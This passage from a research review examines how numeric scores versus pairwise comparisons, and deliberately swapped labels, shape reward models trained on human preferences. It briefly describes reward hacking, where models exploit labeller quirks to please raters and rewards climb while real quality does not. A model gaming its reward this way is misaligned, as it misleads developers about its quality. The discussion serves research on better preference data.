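The team also used different training losses for scores and comparisons, so the loss could have produced the pattern. To address this, they ran an additional experiment with a smaller reward model, in which they converted the scores into comparisons, dropped the ties and trained on the rest with the ordinary comparison loss. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

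| Labels and loss | Win rate when judged by comparison | Win rate when judged by scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, comparison loss | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Scores turned into comparisons, comparison loss | 45% | 46% |
| Scores, regression | 43.9% | 47.7% |

Using the same loss closed about a third of the gap in each column. The rest presumably comes from the labels, although dropping ties removed more than half of the score pairs, and differences of two to four points are not much larger than chance could produce. When the team used the chosen responses to fine-tune Alpaca itself, the differences were in the same direction but shrank to about one point in each column.

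Testing with the same labeller and format that supplied the training data can hide an inherited distortion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on this kind of training, warned that models are "incentivized to exploit idiosyncracies of the labeling process" and called it perilous to evaluate them with the people who had labelled the training data. A model can do well on such a test by pleasing those raters in that task, without having learned what anyone wanted. Changing the labeller doesn't always seem to be enough, since human judges who compared responses favoured the reward model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons.

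### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Another approach is to corrupt the labels on purpose and observe the effect on the reward model. Wu (2026) began *Aligning to Illusions* by testing whether people notice when someone reverses their preference. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and then wrote reasons for half of their choices. For four of those choices, the page asking for reasons presented the response the participant had rejected as the one they had selected.

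Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In 21% of the swaps, participants wrote reasons that matched the response they had rejected. In 35%, the reasons matched the response they had chosen, so those participants may have been writing from memory without looking closely at the page.

The 91% figure suggests that developers shouldn't rely on raters to notice when a label fails to match their preference, particularly if those raters see only one response while checking. It isn't an error rate for ordinary labels, because normal labelling tools don't swap the responses and the participants' original clicks were still on record.

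Wu then trained two reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic, after swapping the winner and loser in some of them. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than companies normally use. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

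The Bradley–Terry formula explains why accuracy holds up. If a share *q* of labels is swapped at random, the share of labels favouring A changes from *P* to:

$$P' = (1 - q)P + q(1 - P)$$

When 73% of raters prefer response A to B, swapping 30% of the labels leaves A with 59%. The fitted reward gap between them drops from 0.99 to 0.37, but A still wins. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect most of this drop. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model's average gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

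Accuracy can also hide changes in which responses a model prefers. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model changed its preferred response in 11% of test pairs. Most of those changes must have cancelled out, with some correct choices becoming wrong and some wrong ones becoming right. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that went unnoticed for months. Fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

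Swapping labels on close pairs did much more damage than swapping them on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% that changed when Wu swapped half of all labels at random. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its preference on 23%.

Swapped labels reportedly do more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. If this holds up, it makes the effects of rating formats more worrying, because a format probably changes more labels on close pairs. But the result is puzzling, because swaps on clear pairs should pull the model harder in the wrong direction. Under the comparison loss, the loss on a swapped label is 3.05 when the model scores the better response 3 points higher, and only 0.69 when it scores the two equally. Wu argues that much of what a reward model learns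 comes from close pairs. The paper doesn't specify which model's rewards determined which pairs were close, so this explanation is hard to check.

Unlike format artefacts, random swaps don't consistently favour any feature. A format that leads 60% of raters to choose the list from two equally good responses changes about ten labels in every hundred, as many as randomly swapping 10% of them would. The random swaps shrink the gaps between responses, whereas the format adds a reward for lists. Wu's accuracy figures may therefore understate the harm from a format artefact that affects the same number of labels.

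Even random label errors may bias a reward model, though. As Wu swapped more labels, the reward model relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. The model trained on pure noise gave rewards close to zero, but it still tended to rank longer responses higher. A format that only made raters less consistent could therefore strengthen a reward model's preference for long answers, even if no rater had expressed that preference.

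Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on undamaged labels. With half the labels swapped, picking by reward was no better than picking at random, but the rewards the damaged model gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. A developer watching only those rewards would have thought the responses were improving. Because the scoring model was trained on the same human comparisons, this test can't reveal distortions already in the original labels.

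### The experiment nobody has published

No one seems to have published a comparison of reward models trained on numeric and verbal human labels of the same responses, with everything else held constant. HelpSteer2-Preference and the experiments by Bansal and colleagues compare scoring responses with choosing between them, rather than numeric with verbal ratings. The derivation shows that a reward model would learn a difference between "5 out of 7" and "good" if the difference favoured some feature of the text. It is still unknown whether the two formats produce such a difference when people judge chatbot responses.

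## Telling a format artefact from a preference

In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response P gives three steps that work. Response Q gives eight steps and some background, but one of the steps does nothing. Raters who score one response at a time give Q an average of 5.6 out of 7 and P an average of 5.2. Raters who see both and pick one choose P 65% of the time. The two formats rank the responses in opposite orders, so a developer who wants to train a reward model has to decide which response people prefer.

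### Which answer is the preference?

Some researchers would trust the comparisons and label P the winner. The idea that people judge two things against each other more reliably than they judge either alone goes back to Thurstone in 1927. The paintings study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, offers some support. Experts sorted paintings into high, medium and low quality through discussion, and the team then drew sets of three, one from each level. Rankings based on comparisons matched the experts' order for 92% of these sets, compared with 86% for rankings based on scores. However, the quality levels were also expert opinions, so this agreement doesn't show that either the levels or the rankings are correct.

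Comparisons don't always produce more agreement than judgments of single items. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, had five people judge AI-generated videos, either by passing or failing each one or by comparing two. Raters agreed on 77% of the pass/fail judgments and 55% of the comparisons. Much of that gap comes from the number of possible answers. The published kappas imply that raters answering at random would agree about 55% of the time on pass/fail and 30% on comparisons. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is still higher for pass/fail, at 0.49 compared with 0.35. The raters were looking for defects such as deformed bodies, which a person can spot without a second video.

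Agreement among raters can't show whether a label reflects a preference or a format artefact, because raters can agree for a bad reason. If seeing P and Q together makes everyone notice how long Q is, more of them will choose P, whether or not length matters to someone with a stained carpet.

A stricter rule, close to Ghafouri and colleagues' definition of a genuine preference, is to count only preferences that stay the same in every format. A developer who applied this rule would leave P and Q unlabelled or call them a tie. That would keep many format artefacts out of the reward model, but it would have discarded most of Bansal and colleagues' data, because scores and comparisons agreed on only 41% of their pairs.

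It is also unclear whether scoring a response alone is equivalent to comparing it with another. A rater who has read P knows that three steps are enough, and may disagree with a rater who has read only Q and lacks that information. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a label means what the developer thinks, either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else.

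A milder version of this view would average the two formats and give P and Q similar rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues accept training on weak preferences but object when answers vary with something a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or presentation order. The dispute over P and Q is about whether the answers vary in this way.

Others would choose the format that matches how people will use the model. A chatbot user normally sees one answer, which calls for scoring each response on its own and so favours Q. A tool that shows two drafts and lets the user pick one calls for comparisons, which favour P. This approach ties the label to a purpose, but the purpose isn't always clear. A reward model used for Best-of-n selects among responses that the user will never see together. The user's purpose matters too, since someone who reads Q may be pleased with it and then waste ten minutes on the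 useless step.

Matching the format to the use seems the most practical of these positions, because it gives a developer a way to choose without assuming that one format is always right. The developer still needs to know whether the format caused the disagreement.

### Repeating the question in the same format

To test the effect of format, researchers take one set of response pairs and randomly divide the raters into groups. Each rater judges every assigned pair twice, with a long gap in between. Some raters score the responses both times, some compare them both times, and the rest switch formats, with half of them scoring first. The analyst then converts each pair of scores into a winner or a tie so that the scores can be checked against the comparisons.

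The raters who repeat a format show how often people agree with themselves when nothing changes. If format makes no difference, raters who switch should agree with themselves about as often. None of the studies of chatbot responses described earlier included this baseline for both scores and comparisons.

When researchers repeat items, they often repeat too few to measure consistency precisely. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two AI responses were, and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay. They gave exactly the same rating in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and in 16 of 24 for overall similarity. With so few repeats, 19 of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 91%.

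That study also reversed the order of the responses the second time, so a rater who tends to favour whichever comes first would look inconsistent. Reversal is a sensible precaution in a test of format if it happens equally often in every group. Memory could also distort the result, because a rater who remembers giving a 6 can enter it again. This raises agreement within a format and makes switching formats look more disruptive than it is.

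### Scores with both responses in view

Even this design changes both the answer format and the number of responses in view. To separate the two effects, researchers need another group that gives each response a numeric score with both on the screen. The difference between this group and people who score one response at a time comes from seeing the responses together, while the difference between this group and people who compare the responses comes from the answer format.

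The usual names for rating formats can obscure how many responses reviewers saw. In the evaluation that *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) calls "pointwise", reviewers saw two responses side by side and gave each one scores from 1 to 5. The name suggests that they judged one at a time, so a reader who compares those scores with the paper's separate comparison study might attribute a difference to the number of responses shown, although both groups saw two.

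*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of all three arrangements. The same professional translators judged the same machine translations in three ways: they marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two shown together, and chose the better of two without marking errors. The team calculated a score from the number and severity of the marked errors. The table shows how well the translators agreed about which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

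| | Scored alone | Scored side by side | Compared side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

For English to German, agreement rose when translators marked errors in two translations shown together, but fell almost all the way back when they chose between the two instead. A study that left out the condition in the middle column, marking errors in two translations together, would have found almost no difference between scoring and comparing. For Chinese to English, all three figures are close.

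In both languages, the rankings from scoring alone and from comparing matched least, as expected when two things change at once. But marking errors takes much more care than entering a number from 1 to 7, so some of the advantage in the middle column may come from the extra work. Song and colleagues suggest that explicit marking made the decision clearer.

Seeing translations side by side also changed how translators marked errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked the same words in both 68% of the time if they saw the translations together, compared with 27% if they saw them separately. Even for translations that never appeared together, the rate rose from 27% to 47%. Translators may have carried over a habit from the side-by-side work. Raters in a format test could also carry habits from one format to the next, which is a good reason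 to vary the order of the formats.

Studies of AI judges also suggest that the number of responses in view matters, though they don't show how people behave. In *MENLO* (2025), language models graded responses on a five-point scale, either one at a time or two together. Grading them together made the models up to 18 percentage points more accurate at picking the preferred response. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) turned models' separate scores into comparisons and found that these didn't match the reference labels significantly better or worse than direct comparisons did. However, many of the models gave every response the same score, so all of their pairs became ties.

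### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose raters agree with themselves 80% of the time when they repeat either format, and 70% of the time when they switch. Ordinary inconsistency accounts for 20 points of disagreement, which leaves ten points for format to explain. A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed in each group to detect such a gap:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

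Here *p*₁ is 0.8, *p*₂ is 0.7, and *p̄* is their average, 0.75. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a gap in either direction when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 293 pairs judged twice in the same format and another 293 judged once in each format.

The figure of 293 pairs per group applies only if the pairs are independent, and several judgments by one rater aren't. If each rater judges 20 pairs and each rater's results have a correlation of only 0.05, each group needs about 570 pairs. Detecting a gap of five points instead of ten requires roughly 1,100 pairs per group, before any correction for this correlation.

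A ten-point gap is also a larger effect than it sounds. Let *p* be the chance that a rater picks response A in one format and *q* the chance in the other. If there are no ties and the second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first, then:

$$\text{average agreement within formats} - \text{agreement across formats} = (p - q)^2$$

Over a whole dataset, the gap is the average of this square. If one pair in ten reversed completely, the gap would be ten points. A format that moved every pair from 50% to 60% in A's favour would produce a gap of only one point, because agreement would be 51% within formats and 50% across them. Detecting a gap that small would take about 39,000 pairs in each group.

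Counting how often a response wins is far more sensitive. About 390 choices in each format are enough to detect a shift in its win rate from 50% to 60%. But a dataset contains many different responses, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out unless the analyst knows which kind of response the format favours.

### Which features gain

Length is an obvious feature to check. Using the same pairs in both formats, the analyst can fit a model in which the effect of length depends on the format:

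$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (\beta + \delta F)(x_A - x_B)$$

Here *x* is a response's length in hundreds of words, and *F* is 1 for labels made from scores and 0 for comparisons. *β* is the preference for length in comparisons, and *δ* is the format artefact, the amount that scoring adds to that preference. If *β* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.3, a response that is 100 words longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 55% of the time in comparisons and 62% of the time when scores decide the winner.

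A noisier format can produce a misleading *δ*, because random error shrinks the apparent effect of every feature. Suppose a point of accuracy is worth 0.6 in comparisons and 100 words are worth 0.3. If the corresponding values in scores are 0.4 and 0.2, raters still trade accuracy against length at the same rate but are less consistent. If they are 0.4 and 0.4, raters give length more weight relative to accuracy than they did in comparisons. The analyst therefore needs to measure several features and check whether their relative weights change.

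Correlated features are also hard to separate. Longer responses usually contain more detail, so an apparent effect of length may be an effect of detail. An analyst who tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level will find one apparent effect on average, so it is best to choose which features to test before looking at the labels.

### Crossing the reward models

The next step is to find out whether a difference in labels affects the reward model. A developer can train one model on scores and another on comparisons of the same responses, then test both on new responses that one group of people has scored and another has compared. Bansal and colleagues ran much of this test, but they lacked an outside measure that doesn't depend on anyone's preference, such as factual accuracy or, in the carpet example, whether the stain comes out. The following results are invented.

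| Reward model trained on | Matches new scores | Matches new comparisons | Picks the more accurate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Comparisons | 65% | 71% | 66% |

Each model scores about seven points higher than the other on labels in the format it was trained on, so each has learned something specific to that format. But this doesn't make either model better at recognizing accurate answers. If the model trained on comparisons had reached 75% in the last column, a developer who cares about accuracy would have a reason to prefer comparisons, and that reason wouldn't depend on using comparison labels as the test.

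The two models need the same number of labels and the same training loss, which means first converting the scores into winners. The outside measure is only a partial check because it can't show which response has the better tone, and a poem or a letter of condolence may have nothing comparable to measure.

### Adjusting scores and allowing ties

Once a test has shown an artefact, the easiest remedy is to adjust the scores afterwards. Correcting for each rater's average and spread, as with Ana and Ben, helps when different raters score P and Q. But it can't change how any one rater ordered the two responses. If scoring alone leads people to give detail more weight, each rater who put Q ahead will still have Q ahead after the adjustment.

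It may not even deal with unusual raters. Song and colleagues adjusted their error scores in this way but still excluded one of the eight Chinese-to-English translators, who marked far more errors than the others. That left 220 of the 377 passages.

Allowing ties deals with a different problem, the false preferences that forced choices create. Many training methods then discard the ties. Lian and colleagues keep some of them by splitting the usual comparison loss evenly between the two possible winners:

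$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. In one video-generation system, two videos that both pass count as a tie, which pulls the rewards of good videos together. This is meant to keep the generator from being optimized towards a few passing videos that happen to have very high rewards. Two videos that both fail don't count as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

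The same caution applies to a tie button. "Equal" can mean that both responses are excellent, that both are useless, or that the rater didn't want to think about it. Lian and colleagues note that it is hard to set a standard for how close two items must be to count as tied. To test the button fairly, researchers could give it to a random half of raters and check whether their labels predict new judgments better than the other half's do.

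### Changing the question or training the raters

The remaining option is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to do this. Participants watched pairs of short routes taken by a van on a grid and said which they preferred. The van lost points for moving, gained one for a coin, gained 50 for reaching the destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The team taught participants these values first, so it knew what a good reward model should learn.

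Many reward-learning methods assume that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Another possibility is that people judge by regret and prefer the route with the better decisions. A van that turns back for a coin can have more points so far than one heading straight for the destination, even though it is making a mistake. The team tried to steer people towards each rule:

- It displayed the points or the regret for each route, without telling people to use them.
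- It trained people to calculate one of these quantities and to choose by it.
- It replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule, with figures for the training and the new questions from an earlier version of the study.

| What the team changed | Rule | Control group | Steered group |
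|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked well but isn't practical, because a developer who already knew the right reward for each response wouldn't need raters. Training worked about as well. Changing the question shifted people about ten percentage points towards judging by the points scored so far. It had no clear effect when the aim was to shift them towards judging by regret, perhaps because they already did so largely.

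The samples for the two practical methods were small, with ten people per group for training and nine for the questions. The significance tests counted each choice separately, although the choices came from few people. The team also excluded many participants for poor comprehension or attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, it excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training.

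Steering people toward one rule can also move them toward another. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to focus people on how much a route improved the expected outcome, but their choices moved significantly closer to the regret rule. Training people to judge by points so far carried over to a second game, but training them to judge by regret did not. The team suspects regret was too tiring to calculate.

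Bringing people's answers into line with a model doesn't make the answers truer. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, and the average was 6.3 out of 7 for regret but only 4.2 for points so far. Both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time, so it would have been impossible to tell from the labels alone that one group had doubts.

The labels that best fitted a reward model's assumption about how people judge did not always train it best. A model that assumed people judge by points so far learned poorly from the labels of people trained to judge that way. With larger training sets, it did better on labels from people trained to judge by regret. The team attributes part of the problem to missing examples, because adding 50 artificial pairs in which only one van reached the destination improved the results. That explanation is reasonable, but it means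 that matching the labels to the model's assumption wasn't enough for the model to learn well.

In the game, the team could check the learned reward against the true one. Most chatbot responses have no such reference, and the team expects its methods to matter more for long sequences of actions than for single replies. A guideline to prefer the shortest answer that works would probably lead raters to favour P over Q in both formats, but their labels would then reflect the guideline. To find out whether the guideline matches what users want, the developer would have to ask people who had never read it, or give each person one set of instructions to use at home and then inspect their carpets.
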